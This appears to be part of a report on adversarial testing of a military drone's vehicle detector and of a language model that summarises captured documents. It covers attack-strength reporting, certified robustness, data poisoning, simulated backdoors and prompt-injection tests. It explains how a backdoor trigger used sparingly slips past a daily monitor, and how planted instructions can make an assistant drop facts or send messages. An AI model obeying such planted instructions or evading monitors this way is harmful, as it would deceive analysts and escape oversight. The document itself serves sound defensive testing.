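Testers who use well-known attacks can still get misleading results, because versions of the same attack in different software libraries can differ greatly in strength. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations and found that only a small group consistently did well. They attribute misleading results to several problems. Programmers rewrite attacks for public libraries without checking them against the original code, and some versions crash under certain conditions. Many libraries return the last change the search tried instead of the best one it found.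 Researchers also give some attacks more computing time than others.

A single success rate also depends heavily on the limit the tester chose. A pattern might hide 5 per cent of trucks when it covers half the roof and 60 per cent when it covers all of it. Cinà and colleagues therefore favour measurements across a range of limits. However, they score each attack against the best result from all the attacks they tested, which may fall short of the best possible. They also studied changes to image files, so the drone's testers can't use their ranking to choose the program that designs the best tarpaulin.

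The measured success rate also depends on how testers combine attacks. Suppose one pattern hides 40 of 100 trucks and another hides 40 different ones. If testers report only the highest success rate of any single pattern, the figure is 40 per cent, but an opponent who knows which pattern suits which truck can hide 80. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting the best attack for each input. For the drone, this makes sense only if the opponent can tell in advance which pattern to use, perhaps from the type of truck.

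### Fixed and adaptive attacks on language models

A fixed attack is one the tester prepared without considering the defence, such as a published list of hostile prompts. The most thorough recent comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025). They tested 12 published defences for language models, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

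Two of the defences emphasise the user's real request so that injected text is less likely to distract the model. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against a model trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Filters are separate models that screen text for attacks, and the most resistant of the four let through 71 per cent of them.

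One defence relies partly on a hidden prompt, and keeping its details secret helped a little. The search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without details of how the defence worked, and 95 per cent of the time with them.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. In a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the people, taken together, succeeded every time. The effort wasn't equal, but a test relying only on software would have missed weaknesses that people could find.

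These attackers had advantages that real attackers might lack. They had plenty of computing power, and when attacking filters, their search could use information about how confident the filter was. Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether each defence could be beaten, not what resources that would take. A supporter of testing only credible attacks could fairly say that the high success rates don't show what an ordinary criminal would achieve. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

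A fixed test can therefore measure how well a system resists opponents who reuse known attacks, but not how well it resists an opponent who studies the system. An army that wants to mislead a language model reading captured documents has good reason to study the model.

### What a certificate guarantees

For some models, one can prove that no change within stated limits will alter the answer. Unlike any number of failed attempts, this proof, called a certificate, covers adaptive attacks and attacks that nobody has invented yet.

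Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain certificates for large models. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to each and runs the model on all of them. The most common answer wins. If that answer has probability *p*, greater than one half, then no change smaller than

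*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result of the vote. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all the numbers in the picture, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With *σ* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.99, *R* is about 1.16.

This is the same formula that relates errors in noise to the distance of the nearest adversarial example, with *p* equal to 1 − *μ*. For an ordinary model, it gives the distance in the defender's best case, but the vote makes that distance a guaranteed minimum.

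Testers can only estimate *p*, so there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) used 10,000 noisy copies of each picture and allowed a one in 1,000 chance of error. Even if the model gives the same answer for all 10,000 copies, *p* could be as low as about 0.9993, which limits *R* to roughly 3.2 times *σ*. More noise raises the limit but makes the picture harder to recognise.

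The trade-off is visible in their results for ImageNet photographs. The figures are the percentage of pictures that the model gets right and for which the vote certifies the answer against any change up to the given size:

| Noise level | No change | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every picture | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| 1.0 for every picture | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
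| Chosen separately for each picture | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The field has improved since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 37 per cent of pictures against changes up to size 1.0, using a model that was 57 per cent accurate on unaltered pictures. But certification is slow. Sun and colleagues needed about 14 seconds for each small CIFAR-10 picture when they used a single noise level, and about 23 seconds when they chose the level separately for each picture.

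Other certificates have no chance of error. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built a network whose output can't change faster than a known rate as its input changes. If the correct answer leads by a wide enough margin, no small change to the input can overturn it. At present, this certainty means giving up a lot of accuracy. Their largest model, with two billion parameters, was 41.0 per cent accurate on ImageNet and certified 22.4 per cent of pictures against changes of size up to 1.0.

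### Why a tarpaulin may fall outside the guarantee

A change of size 1.0 is small. Cohen and colleagues note that, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, it could alter one pixel by 255 or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. Suppose a truck's roof fills 1 per cent of a picture 224 pixels on each side, or about 500 pixels with three colour values each. A tarpaulin that shifts every one of those values by half its range makes a change of 0.5 × √1,500, or about 19, far larger than any in the table.

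The certificate gives no guarantee against the tarpaulin, but the tarpaulin may still fail to fool the model. Cohen and colleagues proved that testers can't get a larger guarantee from the vote alone, because for any change bigger than the guarantee covers, some model would vote the same way on the original picture and still be fooled.

Certificates designed for patches are more relevant. They assume an attacker can change a small area in any way, and they usually work by masking parts of the picture. If one mask hides the whole patch, the model processes only genuine pixels. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) runs the model fewer times and raises the share of pictures certified by up to 13.4 percentage points over PatchCleanser, the leading earlier method. Its guarantee assumes a single rectangular patch of known size.

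Covering part of a picture can also hide the details a model needs to classify it. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to road signs, with one square patch covering 2.4 per cent of the picture. The model had to be right under all 666 combinations of covers. An ordinarily trained model managed this for only 4.8 per cent of signs, since a cover over the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the number. Training the model on partly covered signs raised the figure to 60.0 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered signs was 93.7 per cent with the defence, compared with 99.2 per cent for an ordinary model without it.

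Saxena and colleagues also attacked the improved system with digital patches, and it was still right 85.7 per cent of the time. They had designed the patches against the model without its defence, so an attack adapted to the defence might succeed more often. The certificate gives a lower bound on accuracy and the attack gives an upper bound, so accuracy on those signs against the worst patch of that size is between 60.0 and 85.7 per cent. Adversarial risk is therefore between 14.3 and 40.0 per cent. Few adversarial tests provide both bounds.

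The drone has to find trucks as well as classify them. *ObjectSeeker*, by Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), provides certificates for object detectors against a patch covering 1 per cent of the picture. They set one detector to find 80 per cent of the objects in a standard collection of unaltered photographs. It was guaranteed to find 68.0 per cent of the objects if the patch was far away, but only 22.5 per cent if the patch could be on the object itself. On a harder collection, with the detector set to find 60 per cent, it was guaranteed to find 11.7 per cent if the patch could be on the object. They counted an object as found if the detector drew a correctly labelled box over any part of it.

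Tarpaulins lie on the object, which is the worst case. The main guarantee also assumes that there is one patch per picture and that part of the object stays visible. A convoy could have ten patches, and from above, a tarpaulin may cover nearly everything the drone can see of a truck. Xiang and colleagues state that nobody can certify robustness against "an unknown/unbounded attack capability".

Certificates don't remove the need for reliability testing. Each one applies to a particular picture, and the next flight will produce new pictures. To estimate what share of future pictures will have a guarantee, a buyer still needs a sample drawn from the operational profile.

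### Repeatable numbers and strongest attacks

Reliability testers need a result that another team could reproduce, so they should keep the patterns, software and flight conditions the same and report the success rate with a margin of error. A buyer can then compare two drones or check whether an update has made one worse. The figure becomes less useful as developers learn the test. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

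Security assessors need the strongest attack they can find, even if nobody else would have found it. If one team hides 5 per cent of trucks from the system and another hides 60 per cent under the same rules, a reliability tester may suspect that one team made a mistake. A security assessor should report the 60 per cent, if checks confirm it, because an opponent could use the stronger attack. That figure can only rise as attackers improve, unless the system changes.

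Reliability testers need to fly the red team's best pattern again, because selecting the pattern with the highest score overstates its success rate. Suppose the red team flies 100 patterns five times each, and every pattern has a true success rate of 50 per cent. About three of them will succeed on all five flights by luck, and a report based on those flights would give the best pattern a success rate of 100 per cent.

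Once the developers have seen the pattern handed over to them, it becomes a fixed attack, and any new defence needs a new search for attacks. The old pattern is still useful for checking that an earlier weakness hasn't returned.

### What a result should state

Neither kind of reader can use a sentence such as "the drone resisted adversarial patterns". Both need the details below, for which the examples are invented:

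| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker's goal and the limits on the attack | Hide a truck with one printed pattern no bigger than its roof |
| Access | What the attackers could see of the model, its training data and its answers | A full copy of the model, but no training data |
| Budget | People, time, computing and money | Three people for 15 days, with one graphics card |
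| Adaptation | Whether they knew the defence and designed the attack after it was final | Yes to both |
| Number of attempts | Everything they tried, including failures | 400 patterns on a computer, 12 printed, one flown again over 60 new trucks |
| System version | The model, sensors, software and settings | Detector 4.2 with the colour camera only |
| Measure of success | What counted as a success, and who or what judged it | No report of the truck on a full pass, checked by a person |
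| Result | The success rate with its margin of error, beside the ordinary rate | 41 of 60 covered trucks missed, against 4 of 60 uncovered |

In the last row, the model missed 68 per cent of the trucks, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 56 to 79. A reliability tester can repeat that measurement, and a security assessor can see from the same test that three people with a copy of the model needed only 15 days for the attack.

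A person should check the attacks that an automated judge scores as successful, because these judges make mistakes. Nasr and colleagues checked theirs by hand after finding that the models researchers use to score attacks can be fooled.

The budget is the most debatable item. Athalye and colleagues think it is meaningless to limit an attacker's computing artificially, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no stronger than one that takes one second. That is right for seconds, and probably for a few days on rented computers. But if a skilled team needs two months to design a tarpaulin that fools the drone, the drone may be useful for most of a short war. Testers can satisfy both views by reporting how much time and computing they used and whether the attack was still improving when they stopped. If the success rate had risen from 40 to 68 per cent in the last three days, an opponent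 with another week would probably do better.

When the red team finds nothing, the details of its expertise, time and tools matter even more, because they are most of the result. "No successes in 500 attempts" puts the same upper bound on the attack success rate, about 0.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, whether specialists who knew the defence worked for a month or someone spent an afternoon using a faulty library.

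## What to test at each level, from model to fielded system

Attacking a drone's vehicle detector by itself on a computer is cheap, but it won't show whether the thermal camera would find a truck the detector missed, or whether the crew would notice that a busy road looks empty. Testers therefore need to attack the detector by itself, then installed in the drone, then on a realistic mission, and to keep testing once the drone is in service.

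The National Academies committee divided the risk of attack in much the same way. An opponent can reach a standalone model mainly through the software and data that went into it. Building the model into a larger system adds interfaces and sensors that can be attacked, and operating that system exposes its sensor input and data streams. After deployment, the opponent can also try to influence the data for the next version.

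The Pentagon's AI office published four testing frameworks that roughly match these levels, covering models, systems integration, human-systems integration and operational testing (CDAO, 2024). Elliott (2022) described such frameworks in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* as a way for non-experts to produce "reasonable first passes" at a test plan. A team that follows them will know what to consider but will still need somebody who can design an attack.

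The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter on Air Force practice, puts components and their integration under developmental testing, and tactics under operational testing. If attacks are divided the same way, developmental testers will cover the detector and the assembled drone, and operational testers will cover the missions.

### The model by itself

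An opponent may have compromised the detector before anyone installs it in a drone. Much AI software comes from open-source projects, where an opponent could contribute harmful code or find a flaw and keep it secret. The National Academies committee wanted a well-resourced red team with current knowledge of attacks to examine the component during developmental testing. It also wanted tools that analyse the code both before and while it runs. The security verdict should take account of a tampered library even if the detector still finds 93 per cent of trucks.

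For training data, DoD recommends a data card that records where the pictures came from, when and why they were collected, how the developers altered them and any known risks. If the card showed that 40,000 truck pictures came from the service's own flights and 3,000 from a public website, testers would look for poisoning in the public pictures first.

Reviewers may miss poisoned data, because manipulation of open datasets can be hard to detect. To measure how well the checks work, testers could add 100 mislabelled trucks to a copy of the dataset and count how many the reviewers catch. Catching 80 would suggest that the checks stop most poisoning of that crude kind, but not that they would stop subtler poisoning.

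Testers can also train a detector on the poisoned copy and measure how much worse it performs. They should repeat the training several times, because the U.S. Department of Defense warns that the same training data can produce different models from one run to the next. A one-point drop in score may not mean that anything is wrong with the data. This test informs both the security and reliability verdicts, since an accidental labelling error can do the same damage as a deliberate one.

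For evasion, testers should give the attackers a full copy of the model and limit them to patterns that fit on a truck's roof. The tests should use images from the drone's camera, since the committee found benchmark datasets inadequate for simulating operational attacks. The attackers' success rate and effort count towards the security verdict, and the best patterns go to the reliability testers to use in flight tests.

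If the developers have hardened the model, the red team should also try to extract information from it. The committee warned that too much training on adversarial examples could let an opponent with limited access to the fielded model work out which attacks it had learned to resist, and therefore which printed patterns to avoid.

Some of the software for these tests already exists. Elliott listed four tools that CDAO had available in 2022. Armory, which came out of a DARPA programme, combines attacks and defences for images, video and audio, and evaluates models under realistic threat models. VORTEX evaluates models on streaming video, and the XAI Toolkit helps people see which parts of a picture influenced a model's answer. Themis is a test harness, software that runs many models through the same tests, and its standard "black box" format accommodates models from different companies. CDAO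 also runs JATIC, a programme that supplies software for testing models and making the results reproducible.

The black-box format makes it easier to compare suppliers, but a tester who can only submit pictures and read the answers can't calculate gradients directly. The tester's attack may therefore be weaker than one by an opponent who has recovered a drone. A programme that relies on a black-box harness should also have the red team attack the model with full access.

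### Backdoors and monitors

None of these tests is likely to find a well-hidden backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a four-by-four grid of squares on a truck's bonnet, each in one of eight colours. There are 8¹⁶ such grids, or about 281 trillion. A computer that checked 1,000 grids a second would need about 8,900 years to try them all on one picture of one truck, at one size and in one position.

The trigger could be something other than a grid, such as a spare wheel on the roof or two trucks parked nose to nose. A detector may also respond to near copies of its trigger, which would shorten the search, but testers would still have to guess what kind of trigger to look for.

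The National Academies committee's alternative was to simulate a backdoor and find out whether the monitor notices the resulting failures. Testers choose the trigger themselves, so they don't have to search for it. For the drone, they could proceed as follows:

1. They copy the training data, add pictures of trucks with an orange square on the bonnet and label them as empty road.
2. They train a second detector on this copy and check that it finds ordinary trucks as well as the real detector does but misses trucks with the square.
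3. They install it in a test drone with the monitor and run missions without any squares, to count false alarms.
4. They put squares on a growing share of the trucks and record when the monitor raises an alarm and what the drone does next.

The monitor needs something to compare the detector's answers with. Suppose an analyst goes through the recorded video each day and checks 200 trucks. A healthy detector misses 14 of them on average, and the monitor raises an alarm at 22. A healthy detector will then cause a false alarm on about 2.4 per cent of days. These are the chances of a true alarm if the backdoored detector always misses trucks with the square:

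| Trucks with the square, out of 200 | Chance of an alarm that day |
|---|---|
| 20 | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 2 | 6% |

An opponent who uses the trigger only on the two trucks carrying missiles will therefore usually go undetected. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases but cause more false alarms.

A monitor can also act during the flight. DoD describes runtime assurance, in which a decision module switches from the machine-learning model to a less capable but more dependable one when the first model's output can't be trusted. The module might check whether the current picture is unlike the training pictures, or whether a tiny change to the picture would change the output. The first check may miss a backdoor, because the attacker put examples of the trigger in the training data.

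When a system uses a monitor to switch between its main model and an alternative, DoD wants testers to verify that the monitor detects in real time when the main model is undependable, that the switch works quickly in both directions, that the alternative can do the job and that the combination causes no harmful new behaviour. Testers should also attack the switch. For example, if the alternative is a simpler detector that works only in good light, an opponent could use a pattern at dusk that makes the monitor reject the better detector, leaving the system with one that doesn't work in those conditions.

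The simulated backdoor shows security assessors how widely an opponent could use a trigger before the monitor detected it. It also shows reliability testers how often the monitor would interrupt a healthy drone.

### The assembled drone

Once engineers install the detector, an opponent may be able to reach it through the camera, the radio link, the operator's screen or another program on the drone. The National Academies committee wanted software engineers and data scientists to work together to close these routes. It also wanted the model, test data and testing tools isolated, because they can reveal the model's weaknesses.

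DoD's account of the CDAO framework for systems integration recommends finishing the standalone tests before adding components one at a time and testing after each. The framework lists functionality, reliability, security, compatibility and interoperability as things to test, and it discusses poisoning and evasion under security. CDAO recommends a threat model for the whole system to find the likely failures, though DoD cautions that developing and updating one usually takes considerable expertise and money.

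Engineers often shrink a detector model to fit a small processor, and the U.S. Department of Defense requires testers to consider the effects of this compression. A pattern that fools the full model might fail against the compressed one, or work better. The red team should therefore repeat its best attacks on the drone's processor, using pictures from the drone's cameras. For much of this testing, the team could photograph a parked truck from a crane.

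Testers should measure how many of the detector's errors reach the drone's report. Suppose tarpaulins hide 60 of 100 trucks from the colour camera's detector, and the thermal camera finds 45 of those 60. If the software reports a truck when either camera finds one, the drone misses 15. The attack success rate is 60 per cent against that detector but 15 per cent against the drone.

That result holds only while the engines are warm. If the red team lets them cool first and the thermal camera then finds ten of the 60 trucks, the drone misses 50. The result also depends on how the software combines the two cameras' detections. If, to reduce false alarms, it reported a truck only when both cameras agreed, the drone would miss all 60 trucks, however well the thermal camera worked. Testing either detector alone would not reveal this failure.

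The red team should also attack the connections. It could replay yesterday's video of an empty road, delay a report until the convoy has gone, or shift the coordinates so that a correct detection appears in the wrong place. The results count mainly towards the security verdict, because these attacks require access to a computer or a radio link, while the tarpaulin results count towards both verdicts.

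### The mission

In an operational trial, the people playing the opponent should choose which trucks to cover, which roads to use and when to move, and be able to change tactics after each flight. CDAO's framework for human-systems integration recommends free-play testing, in which participants don't follow a script, because people and AI systems can produce unexpected behaviour together. Besides hiding trucks, the opponent could put out decoys that look like trucks to the detector and distract the crew with a nonexistent convoy.

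To judge reliability, testers should fly matching missions with and without the attack. They should count how many convoys the commander hears about in time to act, and how many of the reported convoys are real. DoD warns that tests of AI may need more closely spaced conditions than the usual statistical designs provide, because behaviour can change sharply with small changes in the surroundings. For example, a tarpaulin might work only when the drone flies between 300 and 350 metres. Test flights at 200 and 500 metres would miss this, but an opponent who learned the drone's usual height might find it.

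Testers should measure the crew as well as the system. CDAO's human-systems framework covers whether users know the system's limits, whether they rely on it as much as its performance justifies, and how they cope with unusual workloads. It recommends assessing training on representative troops rather than engineers or "golden" crews. The U.S. Department of Defense also requires testers to evaluate how well users recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

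Suppose the drone misses 20 convoys under tarpaulins, and crews who don't know about the trick notice something odd in six cases. Crews given a short briefing notice 14, but they also raise nine false alarms over empty roads. The briefing costs far less than a new model, but whether it helps overall depends on what the commander does about a false alarm.

Testers should keep observing crews for a few ordinary flights after they discover the deception, because some may then stop trusting correct reports. If crews ignore the drone for the next week, the attack has helped the opponent in a way that the detection rate doesn't measure.

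Simulation can extend the trial. The U.S. Department of Defense wants testers to connect the live system to simulations so that they can explore dangerous or degraded conditions safely. However, according to the department's account of the CDAO operational framework, simulation is not yet ready for mission-realistic testing of AI, and simulations validated for conventional equipment will probably need validating again. A simulated tarpaulin that looks right to a person may lack the details that fool the model. Testers could fly a few patterns for real and use the simulator only if it predicts which of them work.

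The operational test agency should run the missions, with the red team supplying the attacks, as in the shared test event. The mission results go mainly into the reliability verdict, but the security report should also include them because they show how serious the red team's findings are.

### After fielding

Once the drone is in service, an opponent can learn a lot by seeing which convoys draw fire, recovering a crashed drone and leaving things for the cameras to photograph. Elliott listed adversaries' adaptation, software updates and changes in the data as reasons to test after deployment. In 2022, CDAO was still working out what instruments a fielded system needs and when someone should intervene.

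The U.S. Department of Defense has since made part of this compulsory. Programme managers must set criteria for further testing after fielding, and the test strategy must include a plan for monitoring the system. Test organisations must support tools such as automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version carries a risk, because the opponent may still have tarpaulins that work on it. Testers should keep the old patterns and test the earlier version against them before anybody relies on it.

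Retraining is probably the easiest way for an opponent to influence a fielded detector. The National Academies committee described a trade-off in which keeping training data separate from operational networks makes poisoning harder but slows updates. Fast retraining on pictures from the field may use material that an opponent put there. Testers can rehearse this by planting decoys and altered pictures in a copy of the incoming data, retraining a spare model and checking whether anybody notices before the model would reach the drones.

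Testers should compare each new model with both the original and its predecessor. Suppose the programme accepts any update that lowers the detection rate by less than one percentage point, and an opponent's poisoning lowers it by 0.8 points each time. Every update passes, but after four of them the detection rate has fallen from 93 per cent to 89.8, below the required 90. A gradual fall may also have a cause other than an attack. The committee mentions dirty sensors and slow changes in the landscape, and an update to a sensor's software can also shift the data.

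A programme can't repeat every flight whenever something changes, so it needs to decide in advance which tests each change will require. The matches between changes and tests in this table are inferred:

| What has changed | What to test again | Source for the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The model | All computer attacks, a new search for patterns, and the simulated backdoor if the monitor has changed too | DoD |
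| A sensor or its software | Attacks through the real sensor, and whether other components still catch errors | U.S. Department of Defense for new sensors; National Academies for software |
| The source of training data | Planted poisoning and the checks on where pictures come from | U.S. Department of Defense |
| The opponent's methods | The new attack on a computer, then in flight if it works | U.S. Department of Defense |
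| A drone is missing | Extraction from the hardware, and attacks with full access to the model | Inferred |
| Performance falls below a set threshold | The equipment and signs of an attack, at the same time | DoD for thresholds; joint investigation inferred |

The programme can automate most tests on the bare model, which suits a detector that changes every few weeks, but it has to keep people available to run the rest. DoD notes that test teams and facilities will have to stay open and funded after fielding, when a conventional programme might close them.

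### People, ranges and contracts

This plan needs people who understand both attacks and testing. The Pentagon's job description, DoD Cyber Exchange's *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist*, lists knowledge of both AI security threats and AI test frameworks for a single role. A programme may struggle to hire such a person for every level. These specialists are most useful on the bare model and the assembled drone, where they design the attacks.

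Test ranges are another constraint. According to DoD's account of the operational framework, many programmes lack the time, money or staff to test AI in the wider variety of conditions it requires, and testers may have to find ways to make existing ranges realistic enough for AI. For the drone, a desert range with six trucks would be a poor substitute for a busy road, because the opponent's tarpaulins might work only when the road is full of other vehicles.

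Access to the model may be the hardest thing to arrange late in a programme. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* that many methods from AI research are inadequate for defence programmes because one organisation develops the system and another tests it. A government tester may have a model file they can't inspect and a contract that doesn't mention training data, while researchers attacking their own model can inspect it at any time.

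The U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) wants test organisations to help programme managers write contracts that give access to the datasets, the model's structure and trained parameters, and the training settings. Companies may resist, since DoD expects some of them to treat synthetic training data as valuable intellectual property. DoD suggests that programmes could ask for bids with different levels of sharing and compare each price with the testing that level would save. For counter-AI testing, the comparison should also include the attacks that testers could not run without access. If the buyer accepts a cheap bid that rules out full-access attacks, it cannot measure what an opponent could do with a captured drone.

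### A language model that reads captured documents

The same levels apply to an assistant that summarises captured documents, although the current manual on operational testing of AI excludes it. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) applied a common framework to radio-signal models and language models. It points to a need for further study of metrics, datasets and how to balance tests of tasks whose objectives may compete. A document assistant has such competing objectives. If developers train it to disregard every instruction in a document, it may summarise an enemy order poorly, because the order consists of instructions.

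For the model alone, testers can use metamorphic testing, which checks whether the output responds as it should to a change in the input. In DoD's example, replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change a language processor's output. Testers could have the assistant summarise a document with and without a hidden instruction to leave out a bridge. If the bridge disappears only when the instruction is present, the attack has worked. Testers don't need to agree on a perfect summary to judge this. They should run each version several times, since a language model's output may vary even when the input stays the same.

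In the complete system, the damage from a planted instruction depends on what the assistant can do. If it only writes summaries, the instruction can mislead an analyst. If it can also send messages or redirect the drone, the instruction might make it do so without an analyst seeing. Testers could plant instructions that tell the assistant to send a harmless code word to a test address, then count how often the word arrives with any filters and approval steps in place.

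In an operational trial, analysts would work through perhaps 200 documents, three of which the red team had altered to include a false claim. Testers would check whether that claim reaches the commander's briefing. After fielding, they should repeat the attacks when the assistant gets a new model, a new source of documents or permission to use another tool. Security assessors would use the attack routes and success rates, and reliability testers would use the share of briefings that were wrong with and without the altered documents.

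### Assignments for the vehicle detector

In the last column, the named sources support only the parts mentioned. The other assignments are inferences based on who has the access and skills at each level.

| Level | Attack | Measure | Who runs it | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Harmful code in the supply chain | Flaws found and their consequences | Red team, during developmental testing | Security | National Academies for attack and owner; verdict inferred |
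| Model | Poisoned training pictures | Share caught, and change in detection rate | Developmental testers and data specialists | Both | DoD for checking data; planted errors and verdict inferred |
| Model | Patterns within a stated size | Success rate and effort | AI test specialists and red team | Security, with the best patterns passed to reliability testers | DoD for adversarial testing; verdict inferred |
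| Model and monitor | Simulated backdoor | Alarms, delay and false alarms | Developmental testers | Both | National Academies for the test; measures and verdict inferred |
| Assembled drone | Tarpaulins in front of the real cameras | Share of detector errors that reach the report | Developmental testers and red team | Both | National Academies for hostile sensor input; the rest inferred |
| Assembled drone | Replayed, delayed or altered data | Access needed and effect on the report | Cyber testers | Security | National Academies for data streams; the rest inferred |
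| Mission | Tarpaulins and decoys used by a live or simulated opponent | Convoys correctly reported in time, and crew reactions | Operational test agency, with red team | Both, mainly reliability | U.S. Department of Defense for testing crews and mission performance; verdict inferred |
| After fielding | Poisoned retraining data | Change from the original model, and time to notice | Programme office and retained test team | Both | National Academies for the risk; the rest inferred |
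| After fielding | Extraction from a recovered drone | What the attackers learn and how long it takes | Red team | Security | Inferred |
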